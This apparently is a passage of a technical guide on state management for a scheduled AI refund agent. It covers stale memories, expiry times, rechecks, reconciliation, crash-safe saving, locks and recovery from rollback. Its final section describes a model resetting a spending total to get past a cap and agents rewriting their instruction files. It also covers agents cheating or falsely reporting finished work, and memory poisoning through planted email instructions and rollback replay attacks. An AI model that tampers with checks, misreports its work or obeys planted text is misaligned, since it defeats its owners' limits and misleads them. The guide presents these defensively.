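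A simpler method is enough when two entries explicitly give different values for the same fact. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, used a test in which every fact has a serial number and the highest number is current. Published memory systems scored only 7% to 54% on its simple questions. Reddy and Challaram had a model extract the candidate values and one line of Python pick the one with the highest serial number. With GPT-4o-mini, this scored 10.8 percentage points more than letting the model choose, and the advantage grew from 8 points with 6,000 tokens of facts to 21 points with 262,000. Several other parts of the setup changed at the same time, so the Python line may not account for the whole gain. On more ordinary questions about updated facts, the code scored 57.8% and the model 64.4%, but that difference means little with 45 questions.

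Code is the better choice for comparing two dates, but it also needs a rule for which sources to trust. A customer's email from Wednesday shouldn't override the provider's record from Tuesday just because it is newer.

### Conclusions that have lost their source

A run can correct an outdated conclusion only if it can work out the conclusion again. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) measured what happens when the record keeps the conclusion but drops the facts behind it. Ding and colleagues' survey lists this test among its benchmarks for changing state.

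One problem has seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2, which come to $46. Kwon planted a false note that the pens cost $27 in total, so the model arrived at $55. A new session then received a short memory of the first one and a correction saying that the pens subtotal was wrong and should be rechecked. When the memory kept only the total of $55, neither of the two main models ever recovered the right answer. When it kept the prices and quantities instead, in the same amount of space, they recovered it 99% to 100% of the time. Adding filler text to the total-only memory made no difference.

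An empty memory was safer than one containing an old, incorrect total. Llama 3.1 8B and Grok 4.3 always declined to answer when the memory was empty, but when it contained the old total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Two of the other six models behaved the same way, while the four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined under both conditions.

That caution disappeared when Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many tools do. All six models in this test then often repeated the wrong total, from 49% of the time for Llama to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok. With an empty memory and the same field, none of them produced that total. A refund tool with a required `amount` field puts a model in the same position. Such a tool should let the model report that the amount is uncertain, although the refund harness takes the amount from the order records anyway.

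Kwon's conclusions were wrong from the start, whereas a stale conclusion was once right. The remedy should also work for stale conclusions, because a run needs the same inputs to redo the calculation in both cases. It works best when the source is short, such as a list of prices. When a weaker model had to pick out the source itself, recovery fell to between 49% and 88%.

Links to sources can also disappear during routine cleanup. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a program that merged similar notes and rebuilt their labels from a fixed list of fields. It silently deleted every label not on the list, including one that another team relied on. The developers now have an automatic test that fails if merging loses this information.

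### From conversations to scheduled runs

Most of this evidence comes from conversations about people's lives, and it applies only partly to the refund agent. In STALE, the user's remarks are the only source, so the model has to infer that a broken leg rules out cycling. But the refund agent can ask the payment provider whether the bank has reversed a charge. For facts like that, the danger is smaller than the low scores imply. The scores apply much more directly to the agent's notes and to customers' emails, where only the model can detect the change. Ding and colleagues also point out that benchmarks for outdated state seldom involve real actions, so a wrong answer in them has no consequences.

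Nakayashiki's experiment in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) is closer to scheduled work. An agent inherits six one-line notes about a business, each with a link to its source, and may open two of the sources before it decides. One note records that a targeted discount lost customers and forbids using it again. A newer record withdraws the ban, but the agent sees it only if it opens that note's source.

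Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, opened the relevant source in about one episode in five. They still followed the ban in 77% of episodes after it was withdrawn. When the harness used one of the two lookups on that note, the decisions matching the current record rose from 34 in 150 to 145 in 150. The models handled the new information well once they had it, but they usually didn't look for it.

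The harness in this test had advance information about which note mattered, which is not generally possible. A simple instruction to prefer notes that state a limit on a possible action also worked, but in a scenario where the outdated limit happened to concern the tempting action. The shortage of lookups was also artificial. With four lookups instead of two, the models chose the right note 89% of the time. A refund needs only a few lookups, so the harness can make all of them.

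Here the stale note made the agent too cautious. The shop could have the same problem if the supplier replaced the faulty lamps but the ban on lamp refunds stayed in the file, because customers with broken lamps would get nothing.

### Giving each fact a source, a time and an expiry

The harness can save Monday's approval together with what it rests on:

```yaml
approval:
  unit: order-7731/lamp-2
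  verdict: broken
  source: message 20931              # the customer's photo
  checked: 2026-12-07T10:02:00-05:00
  expires: 2026-12-07T22:02:00-05:00
  depends_on: [no_refund, no_bank_reversal, no_replacement,
               claim_not_withdrawn, lamp_refunds_allowed]
```

To choose the expiry time, the owner decides what chance p of a wrong record is acceptable. Solving the staleness formula for the age gives

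T = −ln(1 − p) / r

For a fact that changes every ten days, a 5% limit gives a time limit of about 12 hours. Time limits differ widely between kinds of fact. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) fetched web pages repeatedly over a week and estimated how long it took for half the pages of each kind to change. The right-hand column applies the 5% limit to those half-lives.

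| Kind of question the page answers | Half-life | Age at which 5% have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Fast-changing | 3 hours | 13 minutes |
| Medium | 15 hours | 67 minutes |
| Slow | 16 days | 28 hours |
| Timeless | 22 days | 39 hours |

These figures measure any change in a page's main text, which is why even "timeless" facts have a half-life of 22 days. The shortest interval between fetches was about an hour, so the 30-second figure is only a rough guess. The shop would do better to set its expiry times by counting how often its own orders and disputes change.

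Code should compare the expiry time with the clock. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents often rely on outdated observations or look up facts that rarely change, and that adding timestamps to the messages didn't make their choices match people's. In Nakayashiki's experiment, showing the date of the latest source beside each note also did little to change the models' lookups.

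An expired entry should trigger a new check but stay in the file, marked as expired, because a later run may need the evidence. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model that edited and deleted old memories got 98% of final answers correct but lost every version of 1.3% of the facts. A smaller model made more wrong deletions.

For a number with a limit, the harness can use a more precise rule. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, divide the distance to the limit by the recent speed of change to estimate how long an approval stays valid. If the shop's account holds $340 and the refund needs $40, the margin is $300. If the balance has been moving by about $100 a day, the approval is good for three days. With a balance of $60, it is good for about five hours. In five simulated computer systems, 3.4% to 24.7% of correct approvals had become invalid eight steps later. With this rule,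 the rates fell to 0% to 1.8%. Some of that drop may come from letting fewer actions through, and the original approvals came from a perfect checker. The rule also doesn't protect against a bank reversal, which changes the balance all at once.

### Rechecking just before the payment

An expiry time limits how old a fact can get, but a recheck finds out whether it still holds. On Thursday the harness goes through these steps before it pays for the second lamp:

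1. It reads the list of facts that the approval depends on.
2. It asks the payment provider for every refund and bank reversal on order 7731, looks for a replacement in the order records, and reads the owner's current rules.
3. If the customer has written since Monday, it asks the model whether the new messages change what the shop owes her.
4. If any fact has changed, it cancels the approval. If a source doesn't respond, it leaves the refund waiting.
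5. If everything still holds, it saves the intention and pays immediately.

Step 2 finds Wednesday's reversal, so the shop keeps its $40. Step 3 would catch a change that appears only in an email, though STALE suggests the harness should ask about the change directly and not just add the email to the prompt.

The harness has to run these steps itself because, as Nakayashiki found, a model that chooses its own checks may skip the one that matters. Listing the facts is also much easier for a refund than for the open requests in STALE, because a developer can write down the five conditions for a payment once, but nobody can list everything that a weekend plan depends on.

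A short gap remains between the last check and the payment. If the gap lasts five seconds and the fact changes every ten days on average, the chance that it changes during the gap is about one in 170,000, compared with 26% for the three-day-old approval. The harness doesn't need to run the model on the photo again, since the photo hasn't changed.

### Acting on the difference

The recheck protects one payment, and *reconciliation* applies the same idea to the whole run. The agent starts by comparing the record with the world, then acts on the difference. The best-known example is Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across many servers. It relies on small programs called controllers, which the Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares to a thermostat. The owner sets a temperature, and the thermostat measures the room and turns the heating on or off to reach it.

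According to Kubernetes' *Resources + Controllers Overview*, a controller that is notified of a change reads the system's actual state to find out what changed, instead of relying on a memory of past events. Engineers call this *level-based*, as opposed to an *edge-based* design that responds to each event separately. Kubebuilder is a toolkit for writing controllers, and its *what is a controller* adds that the controller skips outdated intermediate requests and works directly toward the current one.

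For the refund agent, the desired state is that the customer has received exactly what the shop owes her for each unit:

```
for unit in units_with_approved_claims:
    owed     = amount_due(unit)
    received = refunds(unit) + bank_reversals(unit) + paid_by_hand(unit)
    if received == 0:       pay(unit, owed)       # with the saved key
    elif received == owed:  close(unit)
    else:                   ask_owner(unit)
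```

On Thursday `owed` and `received` are both $40, so the harness closes the request. An edge-based harness would have needed to receive the bank's notice on Wednesday. If its server had been down then, it would have missed the reversal and paid. Reconciliation needs no separate recovery procedure, because whatever remains after a restart or a missed notification "becomes the next input to the loop", as arc42's *reconciliation loops* puts it.

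Reading everything at every run takes more time and computing power than waiting for events. ApeiroRA, a reference architecture for cloud systems, notes that controllers often combine the two, reacting quickly to events and reading the full state periodically. The shop could check an order when a message about it arrives and compare all open refunds with the provider's records every night.

The observation can be stale too. Kubernetes controllers read from a cache, a local copy that may lag behind the real system. *PRR Exception Request for KEP-5647* (2025) mentions that Kubernetes developers had seen problems from this in production. *KEP-5647* itself proposes that controllers track when it is safe to act again after their own changes. Since version 1.36, a controller can find out how recent its copy is (Kubernetes, 2026).

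The refund agent needs a similar precaution. If the provider updates its list of refunds only every hour, the 10:30 run may not find the payment from 10:00. The harness should keep that payment's number and treat any list without it as too old to act on. The harness still needs the idempotency key for a payment whose outcome is unknown.

Reconciliation corrects an outdated view of the world, but it also enforces the recorded intention, even if that intention is out of date. If the owner and a customer agree by phone on a free lampshade instead of the $40 owed, and nobody records the agreement, the loop will find that the customer has received nothing and pay the $40.

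### What a run can't look up again

Some facts in the refund agent's state file are copies of records kept elsewhere, and others exist only in the file. Similarly, a thermostat can measure the temperature at any time but has to store its setting.

| What the run needs to know | Where a later run can find it |
|---|---|
| Refunds and bank reversals that have gone through | The payment provider |
| What the customer ordered and paid | The order records |
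| What the customer wrote | The mailbox, unless someone deletes the message |
| The owner's rule, given in a chat or by phone | Only the saved record, or the owner |
| An agreement to send a lampshade instead of money | Only the saved record, or the people who made it |
| The key and time of a payment that may still be in transit | Only the saved record |
| How many attempts failed, and why | Only the saved record |
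| What a web page or price list showed on the day of a decision | Only a saved copy, if the page has changed since |

The harness can fetch the facts in the top three rows again if it loses its copy, so those fields can have short expiry times. The remaining rows need safer storage and shouldn't expire. Even after a provider stops accepting a payment's key, the owner needs it to trace what happened.

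Facts that a run can't look up may still go out of date. The owner banned refunds on broken lamps because the supplier had promised to replace them, but none of the shop's systems shows whether the supplier has done so. The harness can save the ban with its reason and a review date, then prompt the owner on that date to check whether the ban still applies.

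## Damaged files, overlapping runs and recovery

The owner's ban on lamp refunds and the agreement about the lampshade exist only in the state file, so the shop can't look them up elsewhere if it loses the file. Even if the disk never fails, the shop can lose data when a process crashes while saving or when two runs each save their own version.

### How a crash damages the file

The simplest way to save is to open `state.yaml` for writing, which empties it, and then write the new text. If the process dies before the write finishes, the next run finds an empty or incomplete file. Writing a file this small takes very little time, but the file is at risk from a power cut for longer, because the operating system usually keeps new data in memory for some seconds before writing it to disk, and may write changes in a different order from the program.

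A truncated file can also look complete. If the harness kept the handled refunds at the end of the file, one per line, a file cut off in that list would still parse and have every required field, but the newest refunds would be missing. In the example file, `spent_today` comes last, so the check for missing fields would catch the truncation.

A safer save never touches the old file until the new one is complete:

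```
write("state.tmp", new_state)        # the old file stays as it is
flush("state.tmp")                   # forces the new text onto the disk
rename("state.tmp", "state.yaml")    # replaces the old file in one step
flush(directory)                     # forces the new name onto the disk
```

On Linux, the `fsync` system call does the flush. The table shows what the next run finds if the power fails while the harness is replacing revision 412 with 413.

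| Last step finished | What `state.yaml` holds after the restart |
|---|---|
| Write | All of 412, perhaps beside a damaged `state.tmp` |
| Flush the file | All of 412, beside a complete `state.tmp` |
| Rename | All of 412 or all of 413 |
| Flush the directory | All of 413 |

If the harness skips the first flush, the disk may get the new name before the new text, and a power cut can then leave `state.yaml` empty or containing garbage. If it skips the second flush, a power cut can undo the rename, which matters if the harness has already acted on the save. For example, if it records the intention to refund a lamp, sends the payment and then loses power, the old file can come back without the intention. The harness should therefore send the payment only after the fourth step.

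Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, tested how well mature programs handle crashes. They first reordered the disk writes of six Linux file systems, in 16 configurations, to find out what a crash could leave behind. Then they recorded the system calls of 11 applications, including databases and git, built the files that a crash could produce, and checked whether each application could recover from them. They found 60 places where an application relied on behavior that a file system is not required to provide. Of these, 25 could leave the application unable to open its data, 12 could lose data and 5 could cause silent errors.

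Seven of the 11 applications could lose data that a user would have thought safe. Six of them had failed to flush a directory, and only two had failed to flush a file.

The total of 60 is based on a pessimistic model of a file system, in which a crash can interrupt even a rename. On the real file systems of the time, between 10 and 31 of the problems could occur, depending on the file system and its settings. Renames seemed to be atomic (all or nothing) on every file system that used journaling or copy-on-write, two standard protections against crashes. Some file systems also detected when a program wrote a file and then renamed it, and flushed the text to disk automatically, but this flushing would have fixed only three of the 60 problems.

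The shop could use a database to handle all this. Pillai and colleagues found no problems in SQLite, a small database that runs inside the program, when it used its write-ahead log, and one when it used its older rollback journal. They warn against ranking applications by these counts. Still, a database with years of use is probably safer than fifty lines of new harness code.

### What a checksum can detect

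A checksum is a short value computed from the whole text of a file. The harness saves the checksum with the file and recomputes it when loading the file. If the two values differ, the text has changed since the save. This catches the list that lost its last lines. It also catches a disk error that turns a $25 refund into $75, which a schema check would accept because 75 is a valid amount.

Neither check detects content that was already wrong when the harness saved it. If a bug records `lamp-2` as paid after a refund for `lamp-1`, the checksum will still match. It will also match on an intact but outdated copy of the file, such as yesterday's. Somebody who edits the file on purpose can compute a new checksum. To find wrong content, the harness has to compare the file with another source, for instance by checking `spent_today` against the payment provider's list of today's refunds.

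### Two runs at once

The refund agent's runs normally take a few minutes. Suppose ticket 1051 comes with dozens of photos, and the 9:30 run needs 40 minutes for it. The 10:00 run starts on schedule, so the two overlap for ten minutes. The 9:30 run has already marked ticket 1051 as taken, so the 10:00 run picks ticket 1052 instead.

| Time | The 9:30 run | The 10:00 run | The file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
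| 9:30 | Loads revision 500, marks 1051 as taken, saves | | 501: nothing spent today |
| 10:00 | Still working | Loads revision 501, picks 1052 | 501 |
| 10:04 | Still working | Pays $25 on 1052, saves | 502: 1052 handled, $25 spent |
| 10:10 | Pays $40 on 1051, saves its own copy | | 502: 1051 handled, $40 spent |

The last save erased the one before it, which engineers call a *lost update*. The file now shows ticket 1052 as open and the day's spending as $40 instead of $65. At 10:30 another run will pick up ticket 1052, and only the idempotency key or a check with the provider can stop a second payment of $25. The file has a valid checksum, passes the schema check, and has a normal-looking revision number because both runs counted from 501 to 502.

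The owner's edits can disappear the same way. If a run loads the file at 11:55, the owner adds the ban on lamp refunds at noon, and the run saves its copy at 12:05, the save erases the ban.

Overlap also makes crash recovery unreliable. A new run treats a saved intention without an outcome as a sign that the earlier run crashed, but that run may still be working slowly. If so, the new run sends the same refund while the old one is waiting for a response. The key makes this harmless if the provider accepts keys.

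The obvious remedy is not to start a run while another is active. OpenClaw holds back a scheduled heartbeat while the same agent has another run in progress. By default, heartbeats are due every 30 minutes, and OpenClaw stops any that last ten minutes. But work that resumes after a background command has a default limit of 48 hours, so the ten-minute limit alone would not prevent overlap. Skipping starts also reduces capacity. If every refund run took 40 minutes, the agent would skip every second start and complete 24 runs a day, compared with 36 if each run started as soon as the last one ended.

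### Locks that expire

A scheduler on one machine can easily check whether a run is active. If several machines can start runs, or if the scheduler may start the same run twice, as Google Cloud warns, the runs need a shared *lock*, an entry in a common store that only one run can hold at a time. A run takes the lock before it loads the file and releases the lock after the last save.

A run that dies while holding the lock never releases it, so no later run can start. Engineers therefore use a *lease*, a lock that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it. Third Bit's *Distributed Lock Manager* explains that a lease can still fail if its holder freezes for so long that the lease expires and another process takes the lock. The first process then resumes as if it still held the lock, and both use the file. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the process can freeze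 between the check and the write.

*Fencing tokens* stop the late writer at the store instead. Each time a run takes the lock, it gets a number higher than any issued before, and it sends that number with every request. The store records the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one. Hazelcast, whose software includes such locks, gives an example. Client 1 gets token 1 and passes it to a service. It then freezes while its runtime cleans up memory, so it doesn't send the signals that would have kept its lock alive. Client 2 takes the lock and passes its own, higher token to the service. When client 1 resumes and tries to write, the service rejects the request.

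The 10:00 run has to present its token when it loads the file, not only when it saves. Otherwise the store would accept a late write from the 9:30 run that arrived between the load and the save, and the 10:00 run would then overwrite it. A plain file can't compare tokens, so fencing needs a database or a small program in front of the file.

Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, asks designers to decide whether a lock only saves effort or protects correctness. If a lock that saves effort fails, a user might get the same email twice. Failure of a lock that protects correctness can mean a corrupted file, lost data or the wrong dose of a drug. For saving effort, Kleppmann recommends a single server running Redis, a fast data store, even though it will lose some locks in a crash. A lock that keeps two refund runs from reading the same mail is of this type, but the list of paid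 refunds needs stronger protection.

Kleppmann was criticizing Redlock, an algorithm that takes a lock by majority vote across several Redis servers. He considered it too elaborate for locks that only avoid repeated work, and unsafe for locks needed for correctness because it depends on timing. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who created Redis, defended it as safe in practice. According to his *The Redlock Algorithm*, both agree that fencing tokens give a stronger guarantee where the protected resource supports them.

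A payment provider's API normally has no field for the shop's fencing token, so if the 9:30 run freezes just before it pays and resumes an hour later, its refund request still goes out. The token keeps the late run from overwriting the state file, but preventing a duplicate refund depends on the idempotency key.

### Saving only if nothing has changed

*Compare-and-swap* prevents the lost update without a lock. The run names the revision it loaded, and the store saves the new version only if that is still the current one:

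```
UPDATE state SET data = <new data>, revision = 502
WHERE revision = 501
```

In the example, the 10:00 run's save changes one row. The 9:30 run's save changes none because the revision is now 502, so the harness can detect that another run saved first. The comparison and the write have to be a single operation. If a harness reads the revision from a plain file, compares it and then renames a new file into place, another run can save between the read and the rename. That harness would need a lock around both the comparison and the write, and each run should use its own name for the temporary file.

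*S-Bus* (2026) notes that since 1999 web servers have supported a request header that makes a change conditional on the current version. Agent products now offer a similar check. An owner who edits the scratch of an OpenClaw heartbeat can add `--expected-revision` and a revision number to the command, so that the edit fails if somebody else has changed the text.

Claude's memory store uses a hash, a kind of checksum, in place of a revision number. According to Anthropic's *Memories*, the program sends the hash of the text it read, and the update fails with an error if the stored text has a different hash. The program then has to fetch the current text and try again. If the stored text already matches the new text exactly, the update succeeds anyway, which helps when the first attempt worked but the reply was lost. The check is optional, and without it the update overwrites whatever is there.

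After a failed save, databases often discard the work that couldn't be saved and redo it. The 9:30 run can't do that because it has already paid $40. Even without a payment, it would lose 40 minutes of model work. *CoAgent* (2026) makes the same point about lost work for agents in general, and proposes repairing the conflicting part of the work instead of blocking or restarting the agent. For the refund agent, simple code can make the repair. The harness loads revision 502, adds ticket 1051 to the handled list and $40 to the day's spending, and saves revision 503 with a total of $65. Two versions of the model's free-text notes are harder to merge, which is another reason to add notes as separate entries.

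*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that leaves the repair to the model. Each file has a version number, and every write must declare the version it expects. When STORM rejects an agent's write, it returns the current text and a list of what changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

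STORM also checks the other files the agent has read. Suppose the owner's rules are in `rules.yaml`, and the owner bans lamp refunds after a run has read the file. A compare-and-swap on `state.yaml` alone would succeed, since nobody has changed that file, and the run would save an approval based on the old rules. STORM would reject the write. Rejecting it can't undo a payment that has already gone out, so the harness still has to reread the rules just before it pays.

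### When the file is missing or invalid

If the 10:30 run finds no state file, or one that fails its checksum, it can start with an empty file, stop and alert the owner, or restore the last good version.

Starting with an empty file is fine for an agent whose record only saves effort. A news search that loses its file repeats some stories for a day. The refund agent would lose its list of paid refunds, and its mailbox position would return to zero, so more than 20,000 old messages would look new. Most of the old keys have expired, so unless the harness checks earlier refunds with the provider, the agent would start paying them again, oldest first. The cap limits the loss to $200 a day, but the file also held the amount already spent that day, so on the first day the agent could pay another $200 on top of that amount.

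The harness has to start empty once, on its first run. The shop can keep that case separate by having a setup command create the state file and preventing ordinary runs from creating one, so that a missing file is always an error.

Stopping only causes delay. If the file breaks at 10 p.m. and the owner reads the alert at 7 a.m., the agent misses 18 runs and some customers wait until morning. Stopping is a good default for any agent that pays out money. But the file is still damaged, and in the morning the owner will probably want to restore a backup.

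Restoring a damaged state file requires an earlier copy. The harness can keep the old file under another name at every save and copy it to a second disk from time to time. Some stores keep old versions automatically. Anthropic retains earlier versions of a memory for a set period, even if someone deletes the memory, but not if they delete the whole store.

### Payments do not roll back with the file

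Suppose the newest good backup is revision 412, from Friday at 9:33, and the owner restores it on Monday. That revision still lists the vase as waiting for a photo. The photo is in message 20818, one past the saved mailbox position, so the harness treats it as new mail. The model judges the vase broken, and the harness requests a $25 refund that the customer already received on Friday at 10:00. If the request's key has expired by then, the provider treats the request as new.

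Restoring the file also restores old rules. If the owner banned lamp refunds on Friday at noon, revision 412 doesn't include the ban, so the agent starts refunding lamps again.

A used approval can become usable again in the same way. Zheng and colleagues, whose restored agent repeated a bank transfer, also tested this. In their scenario, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to just after it received the token and tells it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens. In the shop, an old file would likewise show the owner's approval of one refund as unused.

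An outsider may be able to trigger the restore. Zheng and colleagues describe a payee who runs a service that the agent calls after paying, such as one that confirms receipts. The service sends back a malformed reply, the agent crashes, the framework restores it to a point before the payment, and the agent pays again. The payee can repeat this. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) also treats rollback as a security problem, and lists among the causes lasting external effects and agents' failure to replay their steps identically.

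Undoing Friday's payments to match the old file would be the wrong repair, since the customers were owed the money. The harness should bring the file up to date with the payments instead, using the records of the systems that received its requests:

1. Stop all payments.
2. Get every refund and bank reversal since shortly before the backup from the provider, and mark those units as settled.
3. Recompute the day's spending from the same list.
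4. Search the sent mail for messages that customers have already received.
5. Ask the owner about rules, approvals and agreements since the backup.
6. Save the result under a revision number higher than any used before, then allow payments again.

Step 2 works only if the provider's list shows which unit each refund was for, so the harness should put the unit's name in the refund's reference field when it pays. A request that was still in transit when the file was damaged may not be on the list yet. The harness can hold back any unit whose outcome is uncertain until the owner has checked it.

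Step 6 gives the restored file a new revision number so that compare-and-swap can detect stale saves. If the harness restored the old file as revision 412, a slow run that had loaded the original revision 412 could overwrite it and still pass the check.

A separate log of payments would make the repair easier, provided that restoring the state file doesn't also restore the log. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar design, which compares each new call after a restore with a log of irreversible calls. If the new call means the same as a logged one, the agent gets the old answer and the call isn't run again. If it differs, the design blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. They have not yet built the system, and the model that makes the comparison may get it wrong. The refund harness can compare unit names instead, which needs no model.

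Rollback gets harder when several agents share state. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a compensating action for every side effect that a rollback crosses, and warns that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with others that have acted since. Users of the coding tool Cursor have reported that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

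Receivers could make recovery easier. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) argues that most outside systems are designed for human users, whose requests are slow and mostly correct. It proposes that these systems accept one identifier for a whole task and be able to revert everything done under it. It also suggests making changes tentative until the sender confirms them. If refunds were tentative, the owner could cancel any that were unconfirmed when the file broke. Refunds that the harness had already confirmed would still need the procedure above.

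### How rarely anyone studies recovery

Ding and colleagues counted 27 works out of 435 with a rollback mechanism, but that total combines three different abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for the finished steps of a partly completed task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. The shop needs the last of these, which they consider rarer than the total suggests. By comparison, 269 of the works deal with retrieving stored information.

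The figure of 27 is imprecise. A second person independently coded 236 of the works, and the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked for rollback. But even if the true number were three times as high, it would be less than a third of the number for retrieval. Interest in rollback is growing. It appeared in none of the works from before 2025 and in 9.5% of those from 2026.

The survey also includes a pilot test, AOEP-v0, which scores how a system handles its saved state instead of how well it answers questions. In one episode, a user sets a billing value, the system restarts and receives the same write again, a colleague proposes a different value, and the user then asks the system to delete the value. Nine such patterns contain 15 duties, such as recording a deletion, refusing a task whose permission has lapsed, and logging the rollback of an outside action. Another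 41 checks test for leaks, such as a deleted value that is still visible. All the systems that store text used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to read the memory.

| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that follows the test's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Full text, with any of three ways of finding it | 7 | 40 |
| Facts extracted by the model | 4 | 38 |
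| Mem0, an existing memory package | 3 | 36 |

The memoryless system leaks nothing but also meets no duties, so the test scores leaks and duties separately. The three full-text systems found their text in different ways but scored the same. Their models could read in the text that a value had been deleted, but the systems had no field for the current permissions or for a log of rollbacks. Other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did no better. These models are weak by current standards, and a strong one might work out more from the text.

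Extracting facts made the scores worse, apparently because it dropped details such as who had given permission and when. Ding and colleagues did not test whether adding fields for those details would fix this, so the result applies to the setups they ran and not to extracted memories in general.

The larger gap for the shop is that the pilot checks whether a system logged a rollback but not whether it recovered. None of the surveyed works reports recovery either. There is some reason to expect problems, since Pillai and colleagues found recovery code to be poorly tested even in widely used databases, and one database's repair command could damage the data further. The shop can test its own harness with a fake payment provider by killing the process at every step, deleting the file, restoring old backups, and counting how many refunds go out twice.

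## Whether the agent, or text it reads, can alter the state

Killing the process and deleting the file test the harness against accidents, but the agent can also change the record itself. Suppose the shop's model has a general tool for editing files, and `state.yaml` is in its working directory. By 2 p.m. the shop has refunded $190, so the harness refuses another $40 refund, which would exceed the $200 daily cap. If the model then sets `spent_today` to zero, the next check passes and the harness pays. The cap is safe in the harness's settings, but the check compares it with a total that the model can edit. The model could keep issuing refunds all day by resetting that total each time the harness refused one.

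If an agent can rewrite something a limit depends on, the limit holds only if the agent chooses to comply. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) judges agents by James Anderson's 1972 standard for computer security, which requires that nobody can bypass a check or tamper with it, and that somebody can verify that it works. Rules in a prompt meet none of these conditions, and a cap fails the tampering condition if the agent can edit its total. Li and colleagues also looked in coding agents for equivalents of 116 operating system mechanisms. They found a full equivalent for 11 and not even a partial one for 65, most of which were protections.

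Telling an agent not to do something has some effect. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest wording cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than they had without the instruction. An owner who writes "do not edit the spending total" will probably prevent most such edits, but a spending cap has to work even when the agent ignores the instruction.

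### Four causes of a wrong entry

| Cause | What might happen in the refund file |
|---|---|
| Careless editing | A run shortens the goal to save space and drops the word "not" |
| Marking unfinished work as done | A run moves the vase to the handled list, but nobody has paid the refund |
| Instructions planted in text | An email claims that the owner has waived the photo rule, and a run saves this as a fact |
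| Deliberate alteration | A run that the daily cap has blocked resets the total so that it can pay |

The state file alone often doesn't show why a run changed it. A run might set `spent_today` to zero because it misread the date, because an email claimed that the bank had cancelled the day's payments, or because the total would have blocked another payment. The file contains the same zero in each case, so the best protections don't depend on knowing the model's reasons. The causes still matter for deciding what to protect first, because some are much more common than others.

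### Careless edits

*Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness in which coding agents learn to play unfamiliar puzzle games. In one series of runs with a GPT model, the agents in all 26 workspaces rewrote their instruction file. They shortened it by about 5%, from 14,844 bytes to roughly 14,092, by systematically deleting articles and other small words. Twice, a rewrite also changed the master copy outside the workspace, and Wu had to restore it. No rule forbade any of this, and the agents seem to have treated the instructions as text that used up space. Wu concludes that a designer should expect an agent to change anything it can write to.

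Public complaints also suggest that carelessness is more common than tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. It labeled 1,566 reports (43%) as overeagerness, 45 as tampering with tests and 24 as self-modification. Nobody has verified the reports. The real share of tampering could be higher, because users notice a deleted folder more easily than a changed number.

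### Unfinished work marked as done

Tara Research's *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested twelve models as coding agents by asking them to review every file in a set. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not read every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the unread files, so about 55% of all runs ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had read everything.

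The study checked whether the agents had done the work they reported, but not whether they meant to mislead. It also looked at reports to a user, not entries in a state file. But if a harness copies the model's report into the file, later runs will treat a false "done" as true, and every one of them will skip the work.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the data in simulated applications. In AppWorld, among agent designs that announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration. This is a concern for a refund agent, whose tasks are mostly easy.

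### Instructions planted in text

Customer emails are text from outside the shop. Suppose an email claims that the owner has agreed to refund this customer without requiring photos, and the 10:00 run writes that into `notes`. The 10:30 run reads the claim beside the lesson about cracked lamps, in the agent's own words and without the email it came from. *Memory poisoning* means planting text that an agent will save and that will influence its later runs. The sender doesn't need access to the file, because the agent writes the text into it.

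*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one planted text can spread. In the main test, an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through 93 sequences of 3 to 35 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking or team chat. Each task began with a new context window and whatever the memory system retrieved, much like a scheduled run. The researchers added the text to one tool result in the first task and did not intervene again. The table shows the results for five memory systems. For the last column, another model first tuned the text to each system.

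| Memory system | Stored at least part of the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent followed it | The same, with tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

With the untuned text, the agent followed the instruction in only 21% to 25% of runs during the task in which it first read the text. But the memory system stored the text in many of the other runs, and an owner who checks only what the agent did that day could easily miss this.

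The text also spread into new entries. In 18% to 40% of the later tasks that retrieved the untuned text, at least one entry containing it was a copy from a later session. If the shop's owner deletes the note from the 10 a.m. run, the claim may survive in a note from 2 p.m.

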